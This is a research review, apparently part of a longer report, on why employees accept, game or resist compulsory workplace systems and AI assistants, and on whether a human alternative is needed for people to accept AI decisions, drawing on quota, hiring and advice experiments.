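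They expected people who accepted the system to use it more, and people who used it more to be more satisfied. The data supported neither expectation. Acceptance was related to satisfaction but not to the number of queries. The only significant predictor of the number of queries was personal stake, meaning how much a person's future rewards depended on using the system, and it explained only about 5% of the variation.

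This pattern made Ginzberg and colleagues doubt that use was voluntary. Some employees had told them that no other system gave access to the data, and many users had to produce analyses for their managers or for others in the department. The researchers concluded that voluntary and compulsory use probably have different causes. On this view, managers who want people to use a compulsory system more should raise their stake in it, while managers of an optional system should work on getting people to accept it.

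That conclusion is an interpretation made after the fact, because the researchers could not separate people who had to use the system from those who chose to. The measure of stake also partly measures compulsion, since it covered how much the system was part of a person's job and how much others expected them to use it. It is therefore unsurprising that stake predicted use better than acceptance did.

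Ginzberg and colleagues also tried to isolate voluntary use. They reasoned that someone who was merely complying would stick to one or two of the system's 14 types of command, while a willing user would try more. They scored each user from 0, for using a single type, to 1, for using all 14 equally. Someone who divided their commands evenly between two types would score about 0.26. If acceptance drives voluntary use, it should have predicted this score, but it did not. The only significant predictors were access to a terminal and the existence of an information centre for users. The study provides better evidence that acceptance and use do not always go together than it does for any particular explanation of voluntary use.

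### Voluntariness as announced and as felt

The manufacturer's planners show why researchers ask users how free they feel. Moore and Benbasat introduced a widely used questionnaire measure of perceived voluntariness in 1991, and Rawstorne and colleagues adapted it for the hospital. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant more freedom, the nurses' average was 1.95 and their most common score was 1. Most of them felt that use was compulsory, but not all to the same degree. The measure covered the three uses of the care plans together, so it could not show whether nurses felt freer about one than another.

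Vehring and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which management announced that use was voluntary. In 2010 a German financial company introduced chat software that also showed who was logged in to their computer. Managers could have used it to monitor staff, so German law required them to involve the works council, which represents employees. To win its agreement, they promised to keep use voluntary for the first year and not to use the software for surveillance.

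The researchers interviewed 13 employees from ten teams, 12 of whom used the software. Most said they felt free to decide and welcomed the chance to experiment. But the software was of little use to a team unless everyone took part. Some teams agreed to adopt it together. In others, nobody gave an order, but the team leader began sharing information through the software, and anyone who did not use it missed out. One employee described non-users as placing themselves "a little bit outside of the group". Other team leaders took the promise so seriously that they did not dare to raise the subject, and their teams split into users and non-users. Interviewees had also heard of leaders whom management reprimanded for telling their teams to use it.

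Managers had partly counted on this pressure. With earlier systems, they had found that mutual help and gentle peer pressure often worked better than orders. This case complicates UTAUT's finding that social influence matters only under a mandate, because here it affected people whose employer had declared use voluntary. A study that classified the company by its official policy would have counted it as voluntary and missed the pressure some employees felt.

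Peer pressure may be weaker for decision-support systems than for chat software. Chat software is of little use to a person whose colleagues don't use it, but a buyer can benefit from a sales forecast even if every other buyer ignores it. Colleagues therefore have less to gain from pressing each other to use a forecasting system, though managers may still press staff to use it. Thirteen interviews at a company with an unusually trusting culture cannot show how common such pressure is.

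A 2017 review of 61 studies distinguishes three kinds of voluntariness: the freedom an organisation means to give (intended), the freedom people feel they have (perceived), and the freedom they can use in practice (realisable). The review concludes that earlier research had paid too little attention to the third kind. The planners at the manufacturer had little realisable voluntariness because they had no other way to get the data, even though the researchers had at first seen no sign of a mandate.

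The different meanings may help explain why studies disagree about whether freedom helps adoption. Vehring and colleagues cite research from 1997 in which people who felt free to choose were less likely to intend to adopt a technology, and research on distance learning from 2010 that found the opposite. These results could both be right, because a mandate can get people to try something they would otherwise ignore, but the pressure can also provoke resistance.

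### What surveys of intention cannot show

Many acceptance studies never observe behaviour. Rawstorne and colleagues criticise researchers who draw conclusions about use from intention alone. If they had measured only intention at the hospital, they would have wrongly concluded that usefulness and ease of use helped to explain whether nurses updated care plans promptly.

Asking about intention and current use in the same questionnaire doesn't solve the problem. People like their answers to be consistent, and someone who has just reported using a system every day may infer that they intend to use it. The two answers will then agree closely even if intention has little influence on later behaviour. The nurses' second questionnaire avoided this because it came months later, but it still relied on their own reports. Records of what staff do, for instance under a usage quota, don't depend on self-reports.

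Even an accurate count of use is hard to interpret, because frequent use may mean that people value a system, that they use it inefficiently, or that they have no choice. The literature review *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment* argues that where use is compulsory, neither intention nor usage fully shows how people feel about a system.

Researchers still use these models widely, but often to study products that people choose for themselves. A 2026 review of 36 studies that used a revised version of UTAUT found that mobile payment was the most studied system. The older findings on compulsory use come mostly from office, hospital and banking software that did not generate advice as AI tools do. Applying them to the AI tools that employers now require is therefore an extrapolation.

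Acceptance surveys also reveal little about reliance or decision quality. Ginzberg and colleagues' model included users' performance, but company policy prohibited outsiders from measuring it for individual employees.

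## What do employees do when using a system becomes compulsory?

When use becomes compulsory, many employees try a system they had ignored, but some of their use is only to satisfy the rule. The best evidence comes from a company that kept the full text of its employees' queries, so researchers could see what people did instead of relying on survey answers. The study compares a high quota with a lower one, so it cannot show how either compares with voluntary use.

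### A quota of 200 queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China. On 1 March 2025, the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in sales, research, technical support and administration. The assistant searched and summarised technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand.

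Use was voluntary at first, and only 14.8% of employees submitted a query in March. On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered all employees to submit at least 200 queries a month, about ten per working day. Employees who missed the target once received a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

In April, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% followed in May. By the end of June, three months after use became compulsory, 59.1% had submitted at least one query and the rest had never used it.

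The share of employees who had used the assistant tripled within a month of the order, and the order is the most likely reason for most of that rise. This evidence is descriptive, because the order took effect in every branch at once, leaving no voluntary group for comparison. The assistant was also only a month old, and some employees would have tried it later anyway.

In the query logs, 12% of the people who used the assistant in a given month submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Their totals would not have clustered at the quota if they had asked only when they needed an answer. Many also left their queries until late in the month. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, while each of the last few days accounted for 7–8%.

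Gong and colleagues classed 31% of the queries as low quality because they either repeated, word for word, a query the same employee had made earlier that month or had nothing to do with work. They used a language model to label whether each query was about work, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000.

The 31% is only a rough measure of gaming. It may include questions that employees repeated in the hope of a better answer, and personal questions they would have asked without a quota. It also misses employees who reword an old question or ask a sensible work question they already know the answer to. The logs don't show whether anyone used the replies, so they measure how much people used the assistant but not how much they relied on it.

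### What disappeared when the company halved the quota

After three months, branches reported that employees found the target of 200 queries a month difficult and time-consuming. In July, headquarters lowered it to 100 without looking at the query logs. Headquarters announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Nineteen switched to the lower target at once, eight switched between August and December, and 15 still enforced the old one at the end of the year.

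Because of this confusion, Gong and colleagues could compare employees who worked under different targets in the same month. Suppose average use falls from 100 queries to 65 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 95 over the same months in one that does not. If use in the first branch would also have fallen by five without the switch, the estimated effect of switching is a fall of 30. Gong and colleagues made this kind of comparison across 42 branches, adjusting for lasting differences between employees and for changes that affected the whole company in a given month.

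| Outcome, per employee per month | Estimated effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | About +1% to +15% |

After the company lowered the quota, total use fell by 30% of its average level. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall, while the number of queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5 a month.

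Gong and colleagues present these estimates as causal, which assumes that use and sales would have followed similar paths in all branches if none had switched. They found no sign of different trends before the change, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier use of the assistant predicted when it switched. These checks are reassuring, but 42 branches are too few to reveal modest differences. Before July, the branches that switched had averaged 88 queries per employee per month, compared with 67 in those that never did, a gap that could be due to chance.

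The company may also have lost some useful work. The estimated loss was 2.7 work-related queries a month, with an interval that includes a loss of up to 14. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimate rose to 8.7 and became borderline significant. The average loss was small partly because employees who had earlier submitted close to 200 queries in at least one month cut their work-related queries by about 20, while everyone else submitted about 14 more.

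The 7% gain in sales is the most striking result and the least certain. The data cover more than 500 salespeople but only eight branches, though leaving out any one branch made little difference. The change in queries also seems too small to explain the gain. In the same data, each additional low-quality query in a month was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. Sales staff submitted 28 fewer of these queries after the change, which at that rate would raise sales by only 0.7%. The lower target may have helped in other ways, such as by sparing salespeople a rush of queries at the end of the month. The true effect could also be well below 7%.

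After the quota fell from 200 queries a month to 100, employees still aimed for it. Of those who used the assistant in a given month, 11% submitted exactly 100 queries. A quarter submitted more than 110, whereas 5% had submitted more than 220 under the old quota. A larger share of employees could exceed the lower quota without becoming more enthusiastic, since someone who needs 150 queries a month exceeds a quota of 100 but falls short of one of 200.

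### An assistant that staff could ignore

A trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, shows how people use an assistant when they don't have to. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. The agents answered questions about refunds, exchanges and late deliveries in online chats. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of them access to an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

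Agents with access used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats. Almost 18% of these agents never used one, and about 6% used one in every chat. Average use rose during the four weeks.

82% of these agents used an optional assistant within a month, compared with 59% of the medical-device company's staff after three months of warnings and fines. The two groups are very different, so this does not show that voluntary use works better than compulsion. Alibaba's suggestions appeared beside a chat the agent was already having, whereas the device company's staff had to think of a question and go to a separate tool. The contrast suggests that convenience can matter at least as much as a requirement to use the tool.

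Since many agents with access seldom used the assistant, Ni and colleagues estimated two effects. The effect of access is the difference between everyone offered the assistant, whether or not they used it, and everyone not offered it. Managers can use it to judge what to expect from making a tool available. The effect of use is the estimated change when agents who take up the offer go from using suggestions in none of their chats to using them in all.

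| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the whole chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer's rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Customer returned with the same problem within three days | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The second effect is the first divided by the increase in use that access produced. For example, on days with customer ratings, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points and ratings by 0.042 points, so the second effect is about 0.18 points (0.042 ÷ 0.228). This calculation assumes that access changes results only through use. Ni and colleagues found evidence that supports this assumption, as the main results did not change significantly among agents who had access but never used a suggestion.

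Customers were happier and agents were faster, but the assistant did not solve more problems. Ni and colleagues point out that it gave agents no new powers. A quicker, better-worded reply could not get a customer a refund that company rules did not allow.

### Why volunteers differ from conscripts

The effect of use describes only people who used the assistant because someone offered it to them. A mandate mainly affects those who declined, so it would be a mistake to predict its results from this effect.

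At Alibaba, agents used the assistant more if they were newer to the job, had lower customer ratings, had longer chats or handled fewer chats at once. Those in the bottom fifth by earlier ratings used it in about 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for those in the top fifth. Because weaker agents used it more, comparing heavy users with non-users would have made the assistant look less effective than it was. Randomly assigning access avoids this problem.

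The estimated benefits followed a similar pattern. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the bottom fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth, whose customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages. If these estimates are right, requiring top agents to use the assistant as much as weaker agents did could make their service worse.

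The estimates for each fifth may be too large, however. An agent with unusually low ratings one month tends to do better the next, even without help. Among agents with access, average ratings in the bottom fifth rose from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect of 0.81 is as large as that whole rise, which would mean that none of it was natural recovery. Some of the fall among top agents may likewise be a return towards the average.

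Agents also didn't always judge correctly when the assistant would help. Top agents could ignore every suggestion, but the estimates still show harm from the ones they chose to use. Agents at every level used suggestions only slightly more often when the assistant had identified the problem correctly, judging by the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The top fifth used 19.7% of suggestions that matched that category and 15.5% of those that didn't.

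A quota can also lead employees who first used a tool voluntarily to pad their totals. At the medical-device company, employees who had tried the assistant before the mandate cut their use by about 53 queries a month when the target fell, more than twice as much as other employees. About 38 of those 53 queries were repeated or off-task.

### Token quotas and leaderboards

In 2026, news organisations reported similar behaviour at companies that counted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The Washington Post reported in November that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI tools (quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?*, 2026). A token count is even easier to inflate than a query count, because a program can use tokens unattended.

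Some Amazon employees reportedly inflated their token counts by running AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial internal leaderboard, which the company closed in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). One employee told the Financial Times, as quoted by Futurism, that there was "just so much pressure to use these tools".

Inflated use wastes money as well as time. Human Resources Director's *AI tokens are exposing what companies got wrong about adoption* reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI tools by April, and that the software company ServiceNow used up its annual token allocation before mid-year. The article links these overruns to a period when companies urged staff to use AI often and visibly, but heavy legitimate use could also have caused them.

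In October, Amazon told its software engineers that token counts and lines of code were "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. It said that engineers whose work does not benefit from AI should document why and tell their manager, and that it would treat this as "a finding, not a failing". This is close to a right to decline to use AI, as long as the engineer gives a reason. But Amazon still tracks use because, it says, the figures correlate well with results that matter. It suggests that managers find out why the lightest users hold back and whether the heaviest users produce more.

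Both of Amazon's positions can be right. People who get more done with a tool tend to use it more, so a usage count can be informative while nobody is trying to raise it. Once pay or status depends on the count, people can raise it without doing better work, which makes it less informative. The medical-device company could detect this in its logs only because researchers read what employees had typed. A manager who saw only the monthly totals would have concluded that the lower target had reduced use of the assistant by 30%.

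### Surveys of pretending and resistance

Surveys suggest that some employees resist using AI or pretend to use it, but the available figures are weak. An article in Fortune (2026) reports its writers' own survey of 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain. Among AI users without guidance, 17% said they pretend to use it when asked. If the users without guidance are the 46% of AI users who had never had formal training, those who pretend make up about 8% of all AI users in the survey.

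*Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026) reports that three in ten employees sabotage their company's AI strategy. The figure comes from a survey of 2,400 office workers in five countries by Writer and Workplace Intelligence. Writer sells AI software to companies, so it has an interest in presenting resistance as a problem that employers must solve. The survey's definition of sabotage includes deliberately producing bad work and putting confidential information into unapproved tools, but it also includes refusing to use a tool, so it would cover an employee who declines one because it gives poor answers.

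Smith also cites a survey by the bank TD in which nearly one in three Canadian workers admitted exaggerating their AI skills at work. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees also overstate how much AI has helped them. If so, managers who ask staff whether a compulsory tool works will get overly favourable answers.

Employees may also have reasons to hide their real use of AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had, without judging the quality of the work. If a company demands AI use but a supervisor distrusts it, an employee may do best to use AI often enough to record high usage while keeping it out of any work the supervisor will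 read.

Managers may underestimate these problems because they tend to like the technology more. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis of employer reviews on Glassdoor, in which people in leadership roles wrote about AI most positively. Reviewers are not a representative sample, but they include both people who set such rules and people who must follow them.

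### The case for requiring use

There is a good argument for a mandate when employees would benefit from a system but would never find that out on their own. Learning a new tool takes time up front, and the benefit comes later and is uncertain. An employee with a full day's work can sensibly put it off every day, even if an hour of practice would save more than an hour within a month. A mandate makes everyone start learning at the same time. The jump in first use at the medical-device company fits this account, because fewer than one employee in six had tried the assistant while it was optional.

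That argument supports requiring people to try a system, and perhaps to practise with it for a while, but it gives much less support to a high permanent quota. Gong and colleagues accept that a target can be too low to get people past the initial effort, and they do not claim that 100 queries is the best number. Lowering the target did not seem to discourage newcomers, since first use rose briefly when branches switched to the lower one. It is unknown how many employees would have kept using the assistant if the company had dropped the quota.

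Mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply without thinking, according to a report co-written by Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford University who spoke to the Washington Post. *Want Employees to Embrace AI?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes the underlying research, in which Karunakaran and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT company. Those who had to use AI said that their work had lost meaning and that they were less motivated to learn new skills. Interviews alone cannot separate the effect of compulsion from the fear of losing one's job to AI, which employees may feel under any policy.

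The researchers also observed two similar divisions of the law firm for nearly two years. Both had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. In one, the manager presented it to paralegals as a way to work faster. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they would rather do with the time. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more.

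Their manager also gave them formal training, weekly lunches to exchange tips, question sessions with the supplier, and time each week to explore the tool. The comparison cannot show how much the manager's explanation mattered by itself, because of this other support and because two divisions can differ in many other ways. But training and protected time, like a mandate, address the effort of starting to use a tool, and they do so without setting a number that employees can inflate.

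## Is an available alternative a precondition for acceptance?

An available alternative makes a system more attractive, but it does not seem to be a strict precondition for acceptance. Many people go along with a system when they have no other way to get a decision made, though it is harder to tell whether they approve of it or only tolerate it.

### Three versions of the claim

The strict version of the claim is that people accept a system only if they have an alternative to it. Evidence for this would have to show that acceptance stays near zero when there is no alternative, however good the system is. Finding a substantial number of people who willingly accept a system when they have no alternative would refute it.

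A weaker claim is that people accept a system less often when they have no alternative. To test this, researchers need to randomly assign who gets an alternative, while keeping the system and people's control over its output the same.

The claim can also be about what acceptance means. People without an alternative may use a system just as much as people with one, but their use is weaker evidence that they approve of it. To show this, researchers would need to measure approval separately from use, or make the system optional later and see who stops using it.

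The strict version is false if acceptance only means use, because the nurses and stockbrokers described earlier used systems their employers or exchange required. It is more plausible if acceptance means willing use, but the business college that made e-mail compulsory is still a counterexample, since its members were about as satisfied as e-mail users in earlier research. However, e-mail does not advise anyone on a decision, and people may feel differently about a system that does.

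### Control over the output is not an alternative

The experiments on adjustable forecasts cannot show whether people need an available alternative before they will accept a model, because the researchers varied control over the model's output and left people free to use their own forecasts instead. The rise in uptake therefore shows that people like control over a model they are free to refuse. In the first round of the two-round study, the researchers assigned the forecasting method for every group, so they still did not compare people with and without an alternative.

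The same difficulty arises with the F-16 fighter's automatic system, which takes over the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and which the pilot can override. Even if pilots accept this system readily, their acceptance cannot show that the override was necessary, because all of them have it. The override also gives pilots control over the system's output, since they can reject a particular manoeuvre, whereas an available alternative would let them fly without the system.

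### Why a precondition cannot be traded

If an alternative is merely valuable, a better system can make up for its absence. Let *b* be the benefit a person expects from a system, *v* the value they place on having an alternative, and *t* the total they require before they accept. With an alternative, they accept if

*b* + *v* ≥ *t*,

and without one they accept if *b* ≥ *t*. Taking the alternative away raises the benefit they require by *v*, but a good enough system still meets the requirement. A patient might accept a diagnostic system that is five percentage points more accurate than a doctor if they can still see the doctor, and insist on 15 points if they cannot.

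If an available alternative is a precondition for acceptance, no value of *b* is enough without one. Researchers can test this by removing the alternative and then improving the system. If more people accept the system as it improves, the alternative is not a precondition for everyone.

An available alternative could still be a precondition for some people. A fall in average acceptance might mean that everyone is a little more reluctant, or that a minority refuses outright while the rest do not care, and averages alone cannot distinguish the two.

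### Trading control against better results

Schaap and colleagues tested this kind of trade-off for control. They asked British participants whether they would prefer an algorithm or a human expert to make a decision for them, on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The algorithm and the expert each offered either a high or a low benefit, and each either gave the participant the final say or acted automatically. Each participant saw one of the 16 possible combinations, with the algorithm and the expert described side by side.

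In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income, for an expected profit of 3% or 21%. In the second, 210 people received a real £1 to invest on the same terms. In the third, another 210 imagined using a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631.)

| Decision | Shift towards the algorithm when it offered better results | Shift towards the algorithm when it gave the user the final say |
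|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.40 points | 0.50 points |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.04 points | No detectable shift |
| Imagined dating service | 1.30 points | 1.70 points |

The same features made the human expert more attractive, in much the same proportions. People making investments cared mainly about profit, while people looking for a date cared slightly more about having the final say. Schaap and colleagues suggest that success is harder to define in dating and that a bad match touches more closely on a person's identity. Control may also have mattered more in dating because people had less to gain by giving it up. A profit of 21% is seven times a profit of 3%, whereas 95% accuracy is only about a quarter higher than 75%.

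The experiment with real money is a weak test of how people would treat their savings. The two profit levels differed by only 18 pence, and participants' only control was a button to cancel the investment. People may care more about control when a bad decision could cost them a month's pay.

In all three experiments by Schaap and colleagues, better results made the algorithm more attractive, and the size of that effect did not detectably depend on whether users had the final say. If having the final say were a precondition for acceptance, better results should have attracted people only to an algorithm that gave it to them. With about 13 people per combination of conditions, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, but they would probably have detected a strict precondition.

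These results concern control over a decision, not the availability of an alternative. Participants always had two decision-makers to choose from, and someone who objected to both would have had to mark a point on the scale anyway.

### What people pay to keep control

Experiments with money can measure how much people value control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also estimated how likely each person was to get it right. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9%.

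Overconfidence cannot explain the gap, because the lower figure is based on participants' own beliefs, but it does partly explain why people choose to rely on themselves. In a working-paper version of *The Control Premium*, participants chose to control their own payoff 20% more often than people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have. Overconfidence accounted for some of that excess, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

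Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up 8–15% of the expected earnings from a bet to stay in control. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) notes that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues likewise concluded in 2017 that people will pay to make their own choices. This limited price is evidence that control is not a precondition for acceptance, since people would not give up a true precondition at any price. Participants in the quiz experiment also let the bet depend on their partner in about 35% of decisions. That partner was another person, though, and people might demand more or less to hand the same bet to an algorithm.

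### Does a human fallback raise acceptance?

The most direct evidence on alternatives comes from hiring, where the person deciding whether to accept a system is also the one being evaluated. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems. They randomly varied six features of the systems to estimate how much each changed the chance that people would choose a system.

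| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human makes the decision, with help from AI | 27.2 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
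| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

This report counts a human evaluation from the start as an available alternative. Offering one made a system clearly more attractive, but less than half as much as the large cut in wrongful rejections did. This supports the weaker version of the claim, at least for stated choices.

People did not seem to want the alternative mainly as protection against errors, since it was worth about as much to them when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 10%. Wang and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than three percentage points in either direction.

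More surprisingly, respondents valued the option of a human evaluation just as much when a human was already making the decision. They may value having a say in how an employer judges them, regardless of how they would use it. They may also have favoured whichever system had more features marked "available". These features had no downside in the experiment, whereas asking for a human evaluation in real life could mean a long wait.

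Respondents had to choose one system from each pair, so the results cannot show how many would have refused to apply under either. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two further studies in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation. Such a review is a way to appeal, though, and does not let applicants avoid the system.

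For the field experiment in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 67,056 applications for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the voice agent told applicants this.

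Only 5% of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI. Applicants assigned to the AI accepted job offers about as often as those assigned to a human. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, the two groups were also about equally likely to say they would recommend the firm. These results are strong evidence against the strict version of the claim that acceptance requires an available alternative, because most applicants completed an AI interview when the firm offered them no other kind. However, the AI replaced only the interviewer, and humans still made the hiring decisions.

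The 5% may also exclude people who leave before an interview begins. In a hiring experiment in *Better Together* (2025), only about 25% of invited applicants completed an AI interview. The interview took 30–40 minutes, so many of the rest may have been avoiding the effort rather than the AI.

Many people who are offered a human alternative do not take it. Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. The procedure may have raised that share, because the AI phoned anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and then asked for a decision.

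### When people can decline every adviser

Studies that don't let participants refuse a system can make it look more acceptable than it is. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) allowed refusal in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of 121 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. The advisers differed in whether their recommendations and their reasons matched the participant's values. Participants then considered new tasks and said which adviser, if any, they would use in each of three roles.

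| Role of the AI | Choices in which participants declined every adviser | Participants who never accepted an adviser in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | 12% | 7 of 121 |
| Drafts a message for the participant to review | 27% | 16 of 121 |
| Acts on the participant's behalf | 38% | 28 of 121 |

The advising and acting roles covered the same six tasks, including responding to an apology, screening job candidates and dividing a charitable donation. The 26-percentage-point gap between them is therefore good evidence that people become more reluctant when the AI acts for them rather than advises them. The drafting role used different tasks, so its position between the other two is less certain.

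If Park and colleagues had required everyone to pick an adviser for the acting role, 38% of the choices would have been refusals recorded as acceptance. Participants in the experiments by Schaap and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues could not decline to pick an adviser, so some of the acceptance recorded there may also have been refusal.

Twenty-eight participants never let an adviser act for them in any of the six tasks. Keeping the decision may be close to a precondition for acceptance for them, although a much better adviser might have changed their minds. Participants with stronger values also declined advice and drafts more often. The third of participants with the strongest values turned down 41% of offers to draft a message, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

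Most participants accepted an adviser in most cases, even though they lost nothing by declining. But the choices were hypothetical, and every participant could decline in all three roles. The study therefore cannot show whether the option to refuse made people more willing to accept.

### When agreeing is not a free choice

An alternative may formally exist but be too burdensome to use. A job seeker can refuse an AI interview by not applying, but someone who needs the job may not see that as a real option. Their application would then be poor evidence that they approve of the system.

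The survey by Wang and colleagues gives this some support. On a five-point scale, job seekers' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy and still intended to apply, so employers should not assume that every applicant approves. For most respondents, however, the two answers went together, with a correlation of 0.65. The survey did not compare people who had good alternatives with people who had none, so it cannot show that a lack of alternatives caused the mismatch.

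Choosing between an AI and a human interviewer can itself put some applicants at a disadvantage. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built with data from the interview experiment, in which applicants who chose the AI scored lower on language and analytical tests than those who chose a human. An employer that knows this can treat the choice as information about ability. In the model, this leaves weaker applicants worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even when they know how the employer will read their choice. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants benefit from being able to choose.

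Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people may not really be making a choice even when refusing is easy. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for facing a life-changing and often irreversible decision as one's own, while aware of the life one is giving up. People can also drift into a new life through inertia. Ji worries that an AI system can rank the possible paths and make one look settled before a person has had time to question it, so that the person seems to opt but is really drifting. In Ji's account, this can happen even when people have many options and feel no pressure.

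If that is right, an available alternative is not enough to make acceptance meaningful, and surveys that ask people how free they feel would miss the problem. But Ji offers no data and no clear way to tell an illusory choice from a real one. Ji also acknowledges that teachers, families and markets make some futures look more sensible than others. A study could test the argument by giving some people extra time and independent advice before they commit to a path an AI has recommended. If they chose differently much more often than people without that help, Ji's concern would be more convincing. The argument also fits a student choosing a career much better than a buyer deciding whether to use a sales forecast.

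### When an alternative leaves a useful system unused

People who have an easy alternative may choose it even when the system would give better results. In the adjustable-forecast experiments, most participants used their own forecasts when they could not adjust those of the more accurate model. Most staff at the Chinese medical-device company kept working as they had before while the assistant was optional.

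Sunstein and Gaffe warn that if people are especially reluctant to let algorithms influence decisions about health or crime, and algorithms do better there, the result could be avoidable deaths or needless imprisonment. They also point out that people can have good reasons to choose for themselves, even when they expect to choose worse. Some enjoy choosing, some want to be responsible for the outcome, and some want to learn from their mistakes.

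Other people would prefer not to choose. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of a retiree who finds managing money stressful and is relieved to leave it to an automated adviser. Such a person might gain little from having an alternative and might find the choice a burden.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The interview experiment already has most of what a direct test needs, because some applicants could only have an AI interview while others could choose a human instead. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, the experiment's main results compare the AI group with the human group. A test of the weaker claim would compare the AI group with everyone who was offered a choice, including those who chose a human. Excluding them would bias the comparison, because applicants who chose the AI probably liked it more to begin with.

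A fuller experiment would randomly vary three things: whether people have an alternative, whether they can change the system's output, and how accurate the system is. Everyone would need the option to walk away for a modest, known penalty, so that the experiment could measure refusal. The alternative should be about as good and as quick as the system, so that people do not choose it just to avoid a queue. In a hiring study, recruiters should not know which applicants chose the alternative.

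If an available alternative is a precondition for acceptance, almost everyone without one would reject the system, however accurate it was. If an alternative is merely valuable, fewer people would accept the system without one, but greater accuracy would persuade some who would otherwise refuse. Following each person through several decisions would show whether a minority always refuses.

Researchers could test whether acceptance means less without an alternative by comparing people who have one with people who don't. They would privately ask both groups what they think of the system, then after several weeks give everyone an alternative and record who stops using the system. If the people who initially lacked an alternative stop much more often than the others, much of their earlier use was probably only compliance.

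## Why do people rely on automated advice too much or too little?

People over-rely on automated advice largely because they stop checking it. They under-rely on it when they trust their own judgement more than the advice or have heard too many false alarms. Much of the evidence comes from simulated aircraft and factories, where researchers study "automation", which includes machines that act as well as software that advises. The people in these experiments could usually ignore the automation or switch it off, so predictions about compulsory use are mostly inferred from voluntary use.

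### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

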